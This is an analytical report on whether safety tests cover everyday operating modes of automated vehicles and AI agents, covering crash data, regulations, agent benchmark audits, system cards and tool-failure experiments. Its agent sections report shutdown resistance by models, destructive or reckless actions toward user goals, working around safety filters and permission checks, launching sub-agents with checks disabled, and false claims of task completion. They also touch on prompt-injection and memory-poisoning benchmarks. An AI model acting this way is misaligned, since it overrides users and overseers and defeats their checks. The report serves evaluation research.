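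The current version, NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), applies to a crash on a "publicly accessible road" if the ADS was engaged at any time from 30 seconds before the crash until its end. The operator has five days to report a crash that kills someone, sends someone to a hospital, sets off an airbag, leads to a tow or involves hitting a "vulnerable road user", such as a pedestrian, cyclist or motorcyclist. Crashes that only damage property go into a monthly report if the damage probably exceeds $1,000. The operator must report damage below that threshold only if the automated car was the sole vehicle involved or struck another vehicle or object.

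The order's crash report form has a field for the car's movement before the crash, which the recall form lacks. But operators don't have to report how many miles their cars drove or how many times they reversed or pulled over, so crash rates per mile or per maneuver can't be calculated from these reports alone.

Under the $1,000 threshold that took effect in June 2025, an operator no longer has to report a crash in which a human driver backs into its stationary robotaxi and leaves a small dent, but it must still report one in which the robotaxi backs into the other car. The proportion of reported crashes in which the robotaxi was stationary should therefore fall after that date, even if the cars and the traffic stay the same.

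### Who hits whom

In *Characterization of ADS Performance by Pre-Crash Movement and Crash Type* (Wiacek, 2026), NHTSA analysts classified 1,493 crashes from July 2021 to June 2025, nearly all from before the threshold changed. The automated vehicle was stationary in about 60 percent of the crashes with the ADS engaged. The table covers the four largest groups among the 1,437 crashes of cars and other light vehicles.

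| Crash type | Share of crashes | Who struck whom | What the automated car was doing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rear-end | 31% | Other vehicle struck it in 97% | Stationary in 78% of cases where someone hit a driverless car |
| Sideswipe, same direction | 21% | Other vehicle struck it in 94% | For driverless cars that someone hit: stopped 43%, picking up passengers 24%, going straight 18%, parked 10% |
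| Backing and miscellaneous | 20% | In 201 backing collisions, other party struck it in 95% | Reversing into another vehicle in 10 cases |
| Forward impact, no other moving vehicle | 10% | It struck an object, parked vehicle, pedestrian or animal | Moving forward |

The remaining 18 percent are mostly cars that left the road and collisions with crossing or oncoming traffic. Wiacek's presentation does not give a separate total for parking maneuvers.

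In most of the crashes that make up the 60 percent, another driver ran into a driverless car that was standing still, so the figure does not show that waiting is the most dangerous thing such a car does. *Crash Scenarios Involving Supervised Automation* (Espeland, 2026) quotes a typical report from the same data, in which a robotaxi was waiting for a rider in a parking lot with its hazard lights on when a car reversed out of a space and into its side.

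Wiacek's categories show who hit whom but not who was at fault, and other drivers can hit a car partly because of where or how it stopped. Cruise and Zoox recalled software over hard braking that had led others to run into their cars, and NHTSA's table would count those crashes as "struck".

The collisions in which the automated car struck the other vehicle are better evidence on claim 2. With the ADS still engaged at impact, automated cars rear-ended another vehicle six times, reversed into one six times, sideswiped one nine times, and drove into a parked one six times. Reversing thus accounts for 6 of these 27 collisions, or 22 percent, but surely for a far smaller share of the distance these cars travel.

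This suggests that reversing is more likely per mile to end in a collision with another vehicle, which is consistent with claim 2. The sample is small, though, and six events could occur by chance with a true average anywhere from about 2 to 13. The count of 27 also leaves out collisions with crossing or oncoming traffic, because the presentation doesn't specify which vehicle struck the other. A car backing out of a parking space also passes within a few feet of other vehicles, which makes a scrape more likely per mile for any driver, human or automated.

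The same figures count against claim 3. Ten of the light-vehicle crashes (0.7 percent) were reversing collisions, and in four of those a human had taken over or the ADS was not engaged. By comparison, automated cars drove forward into objects, animals, parked vehicles and people 144 times.

### Waymo's comparison with human drivers

Waymo has far more driverless miles than its competitors and regularly publishes a comparison with human drivers in the same cities. The latest comparison, published in September 2026, covers more than 270 million miles through June in Atlanta, Austin, Los Angeles, Phoenix and San Francisco. Waymo's cars were in 82 percent fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance, and 95 percent fewer crashes with a serious injury or death. Both figures include crashes regardless of fault.

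The comparison covers ordinary streets. As Waymo explains, the human figures come from police-reported crashes and mileage estimates for passenger vehicles, excluding freeways. The need for matching data on both sides leads Waymo to leave out two kinds of event:

- Crashes involving a Waymo car that is legally parked between trips, in a marked space or within 18 inches of the curb. Police data treat a parked car as a fixed object.
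- Crashes that a Waymo car may have helped to cause without being touched. Police data don't list vehicles that had no contact.

Neither exclusion gives Waymo an unfair advantage, because both also apply to human drivers. Waymo raises the human injury rate to account for the 32 percent of injury crashes that aren't reported to police, but it makes no such correction for serious injuries or airbag deployments. This probably favors the humans, because any unreported crashes of those kinds make human drivers look safer than they are. The mileage data also don't allow an adjustment for time of day, which could favor either side because crash rates are higher late at night.

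Parking-lot crashes are difficult to compare between automated and human drivers. Operators of automated vehicles report some of these crashes to NHTSA, while official records of human driving often omit them. Any parking-lot crashes in Waymo's total therefore make its record look worse by comparison. Excluding them would be fairer, but the comparison would then omit the first and last minutes of many trips.

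All the rates are per mile, which is a bigger problem for low-salience modes because a car covers no miles while it waits at a curb. A robotaxi probably makes more curbside stops per mile than a private car, so passing drivers have more chances to hit it. A rate per stop could be quite different, but there is no figure for human drivers to compare it with.

The breakdown by crash type still gives a hint. In the data through March 2026, Waymo lists 13 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, 96 percent fewer than the 340 human drivers would have had. It lists 73 rear-end injury crashes, only 48 percent fewer than the 139 human drivers would have had. Rear-end crashes make up about half of the injury crashes in Waymo's chart, but about a sixth of the human ones.

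Waymo's chart doesn't show which vehicle was in front in rear-end crashes. If the pattern in NHTSA's data also holds for those that cause injuries, other drivers hit the Waymo car in nearly all of them, usually while it was stopped. Much of the remaining harm would then happen while the car is waiting in traffic. This would fit claim 3, but it wouldn't show that Waymo's cars handle waiting in traffic badly, since they have about half as many rear-end injury crashes as human drivers do. The improvement is smaller here because a human is still driving the car behind.

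Most crashes at very low speed cause little harm. Excluding collisions with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, 41 percent of the collisions Waymo reported changed each vehicle's speed by less than 1 mile per hour. Waymo considers it currently impossible to estimate reliably how often human drivers have such collisions.

### Harm without a collision

On December 20, 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to a large part of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Some Waymo cars stopped at the dark intersections and blocked traffic, and the company suspended its service. Waymo explained that its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes send a request to remote staff to confirm that they can go. So many requests came in at once that the staff fell behind.

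The cars had stopped correctly but then did not move off, which makes this a failure of waiting. NHTSA's order defines a crash as a physical impact, so an operator does not have to report a stranded robotaxi that touches nothing, even if it delays an ambulance, unless it contributes to someone else's collision. Waymo's comparison would leave out even that collision unless the Waymo car was hit.

Waymo says its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. This is a rare published exposure figure for an unusual situation, but it doesn't give a failure rate without the number of cars that got stuck. Even thousands of successful crossings on ordinary days would have been poor evidence about the outage, because one car at one broken light can get help from remote staff within seconds, while hundreds of cars in a blackout have to share the same few staff. The crossings during the outage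 were therefore not independent trials, as the rule of three assumes.

Picking up and dropping off passengers creates another easily overlooked risk. Espeland quotes a report in which a rider in a robotaxi stopped at the curb opened the rear door on the driver's side as an SUV passed on the left. In another case, a passenger getting in opened the same door into the path of a car. NHTSA's analysts classified both as sideswipes.

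A cyclist in the position of that SUV could suffer serious injuries. If the cyclist hit the door, the crash would appear in the data, because operators must report striking a vulnerable road user within five days. The data would omit a cyclist who swerved around the door and fell without touching any vehicle. If the cyclist swerved into a different car, the operator would have to report the crash only if the robotaxi contributed through "steering, braking, acceleration, or other operational performance". That wording doesn't clearly cover stopping where a door opens into a bicycle lane.

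### What European rules require, mode by mode

Before a company can sell a type of fully automated vehicle in the European Union, an approval authority has to check its automated driving system (ADS). *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) sets the rules for vehicles that drive in predefined areas or on predefined routes, and for automated valet parking, in which a car parks itself. An amendment, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026), added detailed requirements for valet parking.

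| Activity | What the rules require | How the authority checks it |
|---|---|---|
| Reversing | The same standards as forward driving, if the vehicle's intended use involves reversing | No entry in the minimum list of scenarios; optional tests |
| Stopping after a fault | Reaching a standstill "in the safest possible place" | Scenarios that the manufacturer devises; optional tests |
| Responding to a crash | Stopping, then aiming for a minimal risk condition | No entry in the minimum list; optional tests |
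| Valet parking | Avoiding all collisions, at no more than 30 km/h (19 mph) | Set tests with the vehicle |
| Moving off, in valet parking | Staying put while an object is close to the vehicle | Set test with the vehicle |

The 2022 regulation's minimum list of traffic scenarios covers lane changes, turns, emergency braking, pedestrians and cyclists crossing in front, freeway entries and exits, toll stations and valet parking. All except valet parking involve forward driving. The manufacturer must identify and document further scenarios, including failures. The authority then checks the manufacturer's safety argument through "targeted spot checks and tests", and it may test any requirement. It could therefore test a robotaxi's reversing thoroughly on a track or review it mostly on paper.

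Under the requirement for stopping after a fault, the vehicle should brake no harder than 4 meters per second squared unless the failure is severe, signal to others, and stay stopped until its own checks or an operator confirm that the cause has gone. The same maneuver applies when the vehicle reaches the limits of the conditions it can handle, such as fog. The ADS must also record each time it begins the maneuver and each time it reaches a minimal risk condition. Regulators could use these records to calculate a failure rate per use, which is missing from US data. The list of events to record does not include reversing.

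The post-crash rule is weaker. The ADS must "aim to stop" the vehicle and then aim for a minimal risk condition, and it can't resume normal operation until someone or something has checked that the vehicle is in a safe state. In 2023 the Cruise car stopped after hitting a pedestrian and then began to pull over. That seems to fit the rule's wording, although it would have violated the more general requirement to avoid foreseeable collisions.

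The regulation also suggests an overall target of one death per 10 million hours of operation, averaged across everything the vehicle does. If a vehicle spent 1 percent of its time reversing and never killed anyone while driving forward, its death rate per hour of reversing could be 100 times the target and it would still meet the target overall.

Valet parking is the strongest counterexample to claim 1, that modes that attract little attention are undertested. The 2026 amendment lists tests for parking, returning to the user and giving way when leaving a space. Testers cover a sensor, cut the wireless signal and disable a vehicle system to see how the car responds. They also put an object in the car's path in up to eight kinds of location, including on a ramp and around a corner.

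In the test of moving off, testers place an object next to the stationary car, which must not move until they remove it. A similar test might have caught the Zoox fault, in which a car began to move beside a person on the ground. But the object represents the smallest person the system can detect, and the manufacturer specifies its size. A car that can't detect a small child lying down could therefore pass with a larger dummy, unless the authority asks for an additional scenario. The test also applies only to valet parking, so it isn't required for a robotaxi that stops at a curb.

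Regulators gave parking its own tests when it became a product's main task, and they singled out valet parking partly for commercial reasons. Manufacturers could sell no more than 1,500 fully automated vehicles of each type per year in the EU, and the Commission wanted to lift that limit for valet parking first because the systems were ready for mass production.

### The UN regulation and UL 4600

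In June 2026, a UN forum on vehicle rules approved a worldwide regulation on automated driving, as UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reported. On July 30, a notification from the United Nations (2026) started a six-month period for objections. The regulation will take effect at the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of the participating countries object.

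It relies less on fixed tests than the EU's valet-parking rules do. At a session in March, one of the drafting group's chairs said the drafts depend more on the manufacturer's safety management, its safety case and monitoring after release than on "strict test methods and pass/fail criteria", according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for its intended use. A parallel text for countries with a different approval system requires manufacturers to test in simulation, on a track and on real roads, and to show that the ADS can safely perform the whole driving task, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026).

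The whole driving task includes reversing and pulling over when a vehicle needs to. But how much track testing each mode gets will depend largely on the manufacturer's safety case and how closely the authority questions it.

UL 4600, a voluntary American standard for autonomous products, takes this approach further. It calls for a safety case and an independent assessment of it, and lists many hazards that the safety case should address. It doesn't prescribe a set of driving tests or a pass mark. For reversing, a developer could meet the standard with extensive track tests or with a good argument that its cars hardly ever reverse.

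This flexibility helps with low-salience modes because a safety case can cover a mode that only one company's vehicles have. A fixed list of tests includes only the modes that someone thought of in advance, and forward driving can easily take up most of the entries, as it does in the EU's minimum list. But the developer usually chooses the evidence for a safety case, so a mode the developer has overlooked will be missing from both the tests and the argument unless an assessor notices.

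## Audits of what AI agent tests cover

AI agents have no equivalent of the EU's minimum list of driving scenarios, so developers and outside researchers choose their own tests, mostly benchmarks. In 2026, four teams published audits of what those benchmarks cover. The teams sorted the benchmarks by kind of risk, the decisions an agent has to make, the safety rules the test cases imply, and the human occupations the tasks resemble. None sorted them by operating mode, so the results bear on claim 1, that low-salience modes are undertested, only where one of the teams' categories overlaps with a mode.

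### Forty safety benchmarks, by kind of risk

In early 2026 Li and colleagues searched four academic databases and the proceedings of five conferences. They included benchmarks that measured safety, came with enough material for others to repeat them, and let the agent use tools, run code or act in an environment. Forty benchmarks from April 2023 to March 2026 met these conditions.

One author read each paper in full and marked which of ten kinds of risk its benchmark mainly aimed to test. Three language models then checked the answers for mistakes and proposed almost no changes. Li and colleagues caution that this agreement probably overstates the table's reliability, because the models reviewed existing answers and no second person coded the benchmarks independently.

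The last column of this table adds the low-salience activities that would fit under each kind of risk. Some benchmarks count under more than one kind.

| Kind of risk | Benchmarks mainly about it | Low-salience activity that would fit |
|---|---|---|
| Several agents interacting | 9 | None in particular |
| Memory and stored state | 7 | Context compaction |
| Autonomy and control | 6 | Stopping on command |
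| Privacy | 6 | None in particular |
| Malicious instructions hidden in data | 5 | None in particular |
| Tool misuse | 5 | Any that can delete or overwrite files |
| Harmful requests | 4 | None in particular |
| Breaking constraints to reach a goal | 4 | None in particular |
| Harm to physical surroundings and outside systems | 3 | None in particular |
| Robustness | 0 | Retrying and recovering from errors |

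Robustness covers actions based on invented facts, errors that spread through the later steps of a plan, and inconsistent behavior when someone rewords a request. Seven benchmarks address it in passing. Retrying and recovering fit best in this category, but so do many failures of the main task, so the category's zero doesn't show how many benchmarks test those two modes. UndoBench and SecondChance, which are not among the 40, do test them.

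The clearest gap is in memory. Six of the seven benchmarks that test memory cover only memory, and all six test attacks, such as planting false information in an agent's stored notes. None of the 40 benchmarks checks whether an agent still obeys a safety instruction, such as "confirm before acting", after context compaction has replaced the conversation that contained it. This failure requires no attacker and could happen at any compaction, and a long run can involve many.

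Stopping has received more attention, at least when a person orders it. Shutdown Resistance, one of the 40 benchmarks, ran more than 100,000 trials across 13 models to test whether they would sabotage an attempt to shut them down. Grok 4 resisted in 97 percent of its trials. AgentMisalignment, another of the 40, measures resistance to shutdown among other behaviors. Stopping because the job is finished, or because repeated retries have failed, is a separate skill, and none of the survey's summaries of the 40 benchmarks mentions it.

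Thirty-four of the 40 benchmarks are what the survey calls "sandboxed", meaning that the agent works with real or simulated tools in an isolated environment. Only four run real tools in software containers, one uses live systems, and in one a language model generates the tools' replies. Twenty-six of the 40 give the agent a fixed, limited set of tools. An agent with a few simulated email functions cannot leave a process running or fill a disk with temporary files, so a benchmark of this kind cannot score cleanup.

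Li and colleagues argue that less realistic tests make agents look safer. OpenAgentSafety, which uses real tools, found unsafe behavior in 50 to 86 percent of its risky tasks even when the request was harmless. ToolEmu, which has a language model imitate the tools, found failures in 23.9 percent of cases. But that figure is for the safest agent tested, and the benchmarks used different tasks, so realism may explain only part of the difference.

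The way these benchmarks report results also limits their use here. Twenty-four of the 40 measure safety without measuring usefulness, so an agent that refused every task would score very well without ever having to retry or clean up. Only two weight failures by severity, which would be necessary to estimate the share of total harm in claim 3.

### Twelve models on four benchmarks

Li and colleagues compared 12 models on four benchmarks to find out how much the choice of benchmark matters. AgentHarm measures compliance with harmful requests. AgentDojo and InjecAgent both measure how often an agent follows malicious instructions hidden in its data. ODCV-Bench measures whether an agent violates ethical or legal constraints to meet a performance target. The table gives the unsafe rates for four of the models.

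| Model | AgentHarm | AgentDojo | InjecAgent | ODCV-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 4% | 100% | 0% | 24% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 6% | 100% | 0% | 12% |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 4% | 50% | 0% | 36% |
| Grok 4.20 | 74% | 40% | 2% | 67% |

Grok 4.20 had the worst results of all 12 models on ODCV-Bench and the best on AgentDojo. Li and colleagues measured agreement among the four benchmarks' rankings with Kendall's W, which is 0 for no agreement and 1 for identical rankings. W was 0.10 for the 11 models with complete results. Four unrelated rankings would average 0.25, so the benchmarks agreed no better than chance (p = 0.94).

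Ten of those 11 models scored zero on InjecAgent and the other failed one case out of 50, so the comparison rests mainly on the other three benchmarks. Those three measure different risks, so there is little reason to expect their rankings to agree closely.

Still, a model's safety in one situation was a poor predictor of its safety in another, so it is risky to assume that an agent that resists hidden instructions also retries safely. However, the check did not include retrying, waiting or cleaning up, and an agent's skill at those may correlate more closely with its general ability than these four scores do with one another.

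### Six decisions in AgentAtlas

The audit that comes closest to operating modes is by Mazaheri and Mazaheri (2026), in *AgentAtlas*. They distinguish six decisions that an agent may have to make:

- **Act:** carry out a clear and permitted request, such as archiving a named email.
- **Ask:** find out which meeting the user wants to reschedule when two of them match.
- **Refuse:** decline to steal passwords from a shared drive.
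- **Stop:** do nothing more when the file already has its new name.
- **Confirm:** get the user's approval before deleting a billing profile.
- **Recover:** repair, undo or re-plan after a step has failed, instead of carrying on.

Stopping and recovering are low-salience modes or very close to them. Recovering includes some cleaning up, because it covers undoing a failed step. Waiting and cleaning up after a successful job aren't on the list.

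Mazaheri and Mazaheri then scored 15 benchmarks on six axes. On each axis, a benchmark received 2 if it directly scores or labels the behavior, 1 if its tasks merely involve the behavior, and 0 if the behavior is absent.

| Axis | Score of 2 | Score of 1 | Score of 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control (all six decisions together) | 2 | 12 | 1 |
| Diagnosis of errors during the run | 3 | 11 | 1 |
| Tool use | 9 | 6 | 0 |
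| Security against attacks | 4 | 4 | 7 |
| Memory and state | 1 | 10 | 4 |
| Efficiency | 0 | 6 | 9 |

The control row shows that 12 of the 15 benchmarks involve such decisions without scoring them separately. This fits claim 1, but the row also covers acting, which is the main task. The audit gives each benchmark one control score for all six decisions, so readers can't tell whether benchmarks neglect recovering more than asking or acting. ToolSandbox, for example, has the top control score, but according to a comment in the table, it is not primarily a test of when to stop, recover or refuse.

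The efficiency row is relevant to the claim that scoring only end results hides clumsy behavior. OSWorld-Human, a reanalysis of the computer-use benchmark OSWorld, compared the number of steps agents took with the number a person would need. According to Mazaheri and Mazaheri, a score of 42.5 percent under the usual rules fell to 17.4 percent under a strict standard for wasted steps. Repeated attempts at the same action presumably account for some of the waste, but the figures don't separate them from detours and unnecessary checks.

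The two authors assigned the 0-to-2 scores using their own judgment and did not have independent raters repeat the scoring. The benchmark lists in the text and the table differ by three entries, and the counts above use the table.

Mazaheri and Mazaheri also tested their categories on eight models. In one test, the models read 684 short descriptions of situations and chose among the six decisions. Seven of the eight chose correctly 87 to 95 percent of the time. In another, the models diagnosed what had gone wrong in 400 short records of agent runs. When the researchers removed the menu of possible answers, agreement with the expected diagnosis fell by roughly 15 to 40 percentage points for every model.

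This suggests that a test can make a model look better by naming an option the model should think of on its own. An agent at work gets no reminder that it can stop. The size of the effect is uncertain because a language model wrote all the items and their answers, and nobody checked the method for matching free-form responses to the categories.

### Turning a benchmark into rules

Li's team and the AgentAtlas authors judged coverage by reading about benchmarks. Chen, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Who Tests the Testers?*, tried to measure it by experiment. Their method, SafeAudit, works as follows:

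1. A language model reads each test case in an existing benchmark and writes a rule, beginning with "MUST" or "MUST NOT", that would have prevented the unsafe behavior. The rules have to be specific, because general ones such as "MUST verify all data" turned out not to work.
2. An algorithm selects a small set of rules that together cover as many of the cases as possible, and a person removes the duplicates. With all these rules in its instructions, the agent no longer fails the benchmark's own cases.
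3. A language model works out sequences of tool calls that a real user might trigger and looks for points where each could go wrong. It turns them into 500 new test cases for each environment, such as email or travel booking.
4. The agent attempts the new cases while the researchers add the rules to its instructions one at a time. After each addition, they remove the cases that a judging model now rates as safe.
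5. The cases that remain unsafe after the last rule, as a share of all the new cases, are the "uncovered rate".

Chen and colleagues applied this to three benchmarks with four environments each, using three small models as agents. They report that existing benchmarks miss more than 20 percent of unsafe patterns. Across all 36 combinations of environment and model, the share missed averages about 31 percent and ranges from 5.6 to 78.0 percent. It averages about 46 percent for Agent-SafetyBench, 35 percent for ToolSafety and 13 percent for AgentHarm. No AgentHarm combination reached 20 percent.

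A high rate means that the benchmark's lessons, written as rules, did not keep this agent safe in these new cases. Three of the results are evidence against reading the rate as the share of real dangers that the benchmark misses.

The rate depends heavily on the agent. In Agent-SafetyBench's email environment, it was 56.4 percent for GPT-4o-mini and 9.8 percent for GPT-5. Because the benchmark was the same, much of the difference must come from how well each model applies a rule to an unfamiliar case.

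The rate also depends on how the new cases are written. For GPT-4o-mini in the health environment, it was 69.6 percent with SafeAudit's cases and 20.2 percent with cases that a language model wrote from a simple description of the agent. Neither set of cases is a sample of real use, so neither rate predicts how often users would encounter problems.

The judging model is 91.5 percent accurate, so its error rate is higher than some of the lowest uncovered rates. Using a different judge lowered the email figure for GPT-4o-mini from 56.4 to 45.8 percent, although SafeAudit still found more unsafe cases than the simpler method.

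SafeAudit could in principle provide evidence about operating modes. Its case generator considers failures when the agent looks something up, when it carries out an action, and when it should check that the action worked. If the agent skips that check, a careless retry can lead to a double payment. But Chen and colleagues don't report the uncovered rate for each stage. The example they describe at length is a failure of the main task, in which an agent replied to the right email about an invoice but took the payment link from a different one. Benchmarks evidently have gaps in their coverage of ordinary work too.

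### Benchmark tasks and American jobs

*How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues, 2026) is the largest of the four audits. It compares 43 agent benchmarks, with 72,342 tasks in total, to a US government database of 1,016 occupations. A language model read the instructions for a sample of 10,288 tasks and assigned each one to the fields of work and the skills it involves. When two people checked 90 of the results, they and the model agreed about 90 percent of the time.

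The benchmarks concentrate on computing and mathematics, a field with 7.6 percent of US employment. Other fields get very little coverage, even where people do most of the work on computers. The researchers estimate that management is 88 percent digital, but it accounts for 1.4 percent of the benchmark examples. They estimate that legal work is 70 percent digital, and it accounts for 0.3 percent.

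The benchmarks also mostly test two skills, getting information and working with computers. Wang and colleagues weighted each skill by its importance in each job and found that these two represent only 3.1 and 2.4 percent of employment, respectively. The benchmarks rarely test interacting with other people, which matters in most jobs.

Sampling affects these shares. WorkArena has 16,833 tasks and SWE-bench has 2,294, but each contributed 300 to the sample. The shares therefore describe variety among benchmarks better than the total volume of testing.

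Wang and colleagues think designers favor tasks that are easy to state and check, but they inferred this from the pattern and did not ask any designers. The same preference could explain why benchmarks score end results but not the steps the agent took to reach them.

The same operating modes occur in different fields of work. An agent doing accounts and an agent writing software, for example, both retry failed uploads and delete temporary files. Benchmark designers could therefore correct every imbalance that Wang and colleagues found without improving the poor coverage of those modes.

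### What three scoring rules would catch

Whether a test covers a mode depends partly on how it is scored, which can be checked in each benchmark's scoring rules. For example, the rules for SWE-bench Verified, τ-bench and OSWorld, three of the best-known agent benchmarks, show whether an agent loses credit if it completes its task but also charges a customer twice, leaves a process running or deletes an unrelated file.

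SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 real problems from open-source software projects. The agent produces a patch, which is a list of changes to the project's code. The evaluators apply the patch to a clean copy of the project and run two sets of tests: some that should start passing once the problem is solved, and others that passed before and should still pass. The score depends only on these tests. If the agent left a server running on its own machine or deleted files outside the project, the tests would not detect it because they run on the clean copy. A patch that deletes an unrelated file changes the score only if one of the tests depends on that file.

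In τ-bench, the agent is a customer-service representative for an online store or an airline. It talks to a simulated customer and changes records in a database. At the end, the evaluators compare the whole database with the one the correct actions would have produced, and check whether the agent gave the customer any information the task required. An agent that made a second booking or cancelled someone else's order would fail the task, because the databases would differ.

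OSWorld gives the agent a full desktop computer with a browser, office programs and other software. Each of its 369 tasks has its own script for checking the final state. A script for a spreadsheet task might only compare the saved spreadsheet with a correct version, so it would miss a photo that the agent deleted from another folder.

| Benchmark | Charges or books twice | Leaves a process running | Deletes an unrelated file or record |
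|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | Does not arise | No effect on the score | Changes the score only if the deletion is in the patch and breaks a test |
| τ-bench | Task fails | Does not arise | Task fails |
| OSWorld | Depends on the task's script | Depends on the task's script | Depends on the task's script |

τ-bench has the strictest rule, but it seldom creates the situation in which agents make double bookings by accident. Its simulated tools reply reliably, so the agent never has to wonder whether a booking went through. τ-bench would score a bad retry but hardly ever provokes one. HippoCamp has the opposite gap, because its agents do encounter broken tools but it doesn't score how they respond.

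These rules are reasonable for their purpose, because SWE-bench Verified measures whether an agent can fix software, and a leftover process doesn't affect whether the fix works. But people are wrong to treat a high score as evidence that the agent is safe to leave alone with their files. Mazaheri and Mazaheri make the related point that a count of solved problems doesn't show whether the agent "took an unsafe path" to the solution.

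### Developers' own tests

Models are also tested outside public benchmarks. When developers release a model, they usually publish a system card, a long report on its abilities and safety tests. Some of these tests directly concern destructive actions.

The most specific example is Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, which has a section on destructive or reckless actions in pursuit of goals that users set. Anthropic measured these actions with a purpose-built artificial environment and with a test that resamples the model's behavior in earlier coding sessions. This is direct evidence against a broad version of claim 1, because Anthropic identified destructive side effects as a problem and designed tests for them.

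In June, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5 still sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goals, and that the model's internal activity during these actions indicated it was aware of crossing a line.

The agent safety chapter of Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 (September 1, 2026) has two parts, one on malicious use and one on hidden instructions from attackers. Both cover dangers that start with a person who intends harm. No heading in the card mentions destructive actions, retries, stopping or waiting, though the card's broad audit of the model's behavior could still include tests of these. That audit found Mythos 5.1 less likely than earlier models to ignore explicit constraints or falsely claim that it had finished a task.

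Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, from later that month, summarizes its agent safety tests under the same two subjects. The card for Claude Fable 5.2 appears to do the same, judging by the outline of Mowshowitz's commentary *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), which focuses on what is new in the card.

The card for Mythos 5.1 also includes a failure rate from real use inside Anthropic. The company caught the model working around safety filters or broken permission checks, and launching helper agents with permission checks turned off, in fewer than 0.01 percent of the completions it monitored.

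A model can work around a broken permission check only when it encounters one, so the overall rate of 0.01 percent could be low just because broken checks are rare. If, hypothetically, a check broke in one completion out of 1,000, that rate could mean that the model works around as many as 10 percent of the broken checks.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), also from September, covers tests in realistic browsing and office environments. OpenAI found the model significantly less likely than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, to take potentially destructive actions, such as making unauthorized transactions or causing data loss. The card's overview gives no rates for these actions, but it does give one figure for coding. In a simulation with more than 54,000 tasks from OpenAI's internal use of Codex, GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misaligned behavior as GPT-5.6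 Sol.

The sample has two advantages over most benchmarks. It comes from actual work, so common low-salience modes should appear in it about as often as they do inside OpenAI. It is also large enough to include some rare modes. A mode that occurs in one task out of 1,000 would appear in about 54 of the sampled tasks. But the overview combines all modes in a single figure, which could halve even if cleanup became more dangerous, as long as the model improved enough in other modes.

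By contrast, OpenAI gives a precise figure for how often the model resisted hidden instructions from attackers, which rose from 96.23 to 99.79 percent. This measure may be more precise partly because testers can easily count attacks, whereas counting the occasions when an agent might have deleted the wrong file requires judging every step.

At the end of September, OpenAI added an appendix to the card about "dots", always-on agents that run on GPT-6 Astra. These agents probably spend much of their time waiting for messages, deadlines or other programs. They would then wait far more than a coding agent that starts when the user gives it a job and finishes when the job is done. Results from coding tasks are a poor guide to how always-on agents behave while waiting, however many tasks the simulation contains.

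### How far the audits support claim 1

The evidence that safety evaluations miss everyday operating modes is strongest for context compaction, because long-running agents use it many times in a single run and none of the 40 safety benchmarks tests whether safety instructions survive compaction. This finding covers only public benchmarks up to March 2026.

The claim that retrying and cleaning up go untested has moderate support. Two of the three scoring rules above could miss serious side effects, and few of the benchmarks in AgentAtlas score an agent's control decisions separately. But UndoBench and SecondChance test recovery, τ-bench penalizes unwanted changes to its database, and Anthropic and OpenAI both test for destructive actions. Evaluators have noticed the problem, though they rarely publish a failure rate for each mode.

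None of the four audits has a category for waiting. Test designers may have neglected it, or the auditors may have overlooked it. The audits don't show which, because the auditors would have put even a benchmark that tested waiting thoroughly under another heading.

Another difficulty is that claim 1 is specifically about low-salience modes, while SafeAudit and the occupation study both found large gaps in the coverage of main tasks. If benchmarks cover everything thinly, low-salience modes may be covered no worse than the rest. To show that they are covered worse, researchers would need to count the tests for each mode and compare those counts with how often each mode is used.

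Wang and colleagues' method could supply much of this. A language model could label benchmark runs by operating mode, as it labeled tasks by occupation, and usage logs could replace employment figures. The model would need records of complete runs, because task instructions rarely show whether the agent will have to retry, wait or clean up. Researchers would also have to check the scoring code to see whether a failure in each mode changes the result.

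## Experiments that make an agent's tools fail

The audits found few public benchmarks that score how an agent retries or recovers, but in 2026 at least eight teams published experiments in which they made an agent's tools fail on purpose and recorded what happened. Because the experimenters count every fault, they can calculate a failure rate per use, which is almost never possible with recalls and bug reports.

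### A lost confirmation

*UndoBench* illustrates the problem with an agent that renews a subscription:

1. The agent asks a payment service to renew the subscription and charge the customer 1,200.
2. The service charges the card.
3. The network drops the service's reply.
4. The agent's software stops waiting and reports a timeout.
5. The agent, or the harness on its behalf, sends the request again, and the service charges the card a second time.

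The agent would get the same timeout if the request had never reached the service, in which case resending the request would be right. Giving up avoids a double charge but may leave the subscription unpaid. A test that checks only whether the subscription is active at the end would pass an agent that charged twice.

One remedy is an idempotency key, a unique label that the client attaches to the request. The service stores the label with the result. If another request arrives with the same label, the service returns the stored result and doesn't charge again. This works only if the service supports keys and the retry uses the same key as the first request.

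The other remedy is to check before retrying. In *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures*, Mansoor, Phadke and Rana (2026) built a wrapper that does this automatically. After an ambiguous error, it waits briefly and checks whether the change happened. If it did, the wrapper reports success. If the answer is unclear, it waits and checks again. It repeats the request, with the original key, only if the change is missing. The check has to cover the whole change, since an invoice record can exist and still lack its amount.

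The two remedies protect against different faults:

| What happened to the first request | Retry at once | Check, then retry | Use the same key every time |
|---|---|---|---|
| It never arrived | One charge | One charge | One charge |
| It took effect, but the confirmation was lost | Two charges | One charge | One charge |
| It is still on its way and will take effect later | Two charges | Two charges if the check comes too early | One charge |
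| The network delivered it twice and reported success | Two charges, with no error to prompt a retry | Two charges, with no error to prompt a check | One charge |

### UndoBench's paired runs

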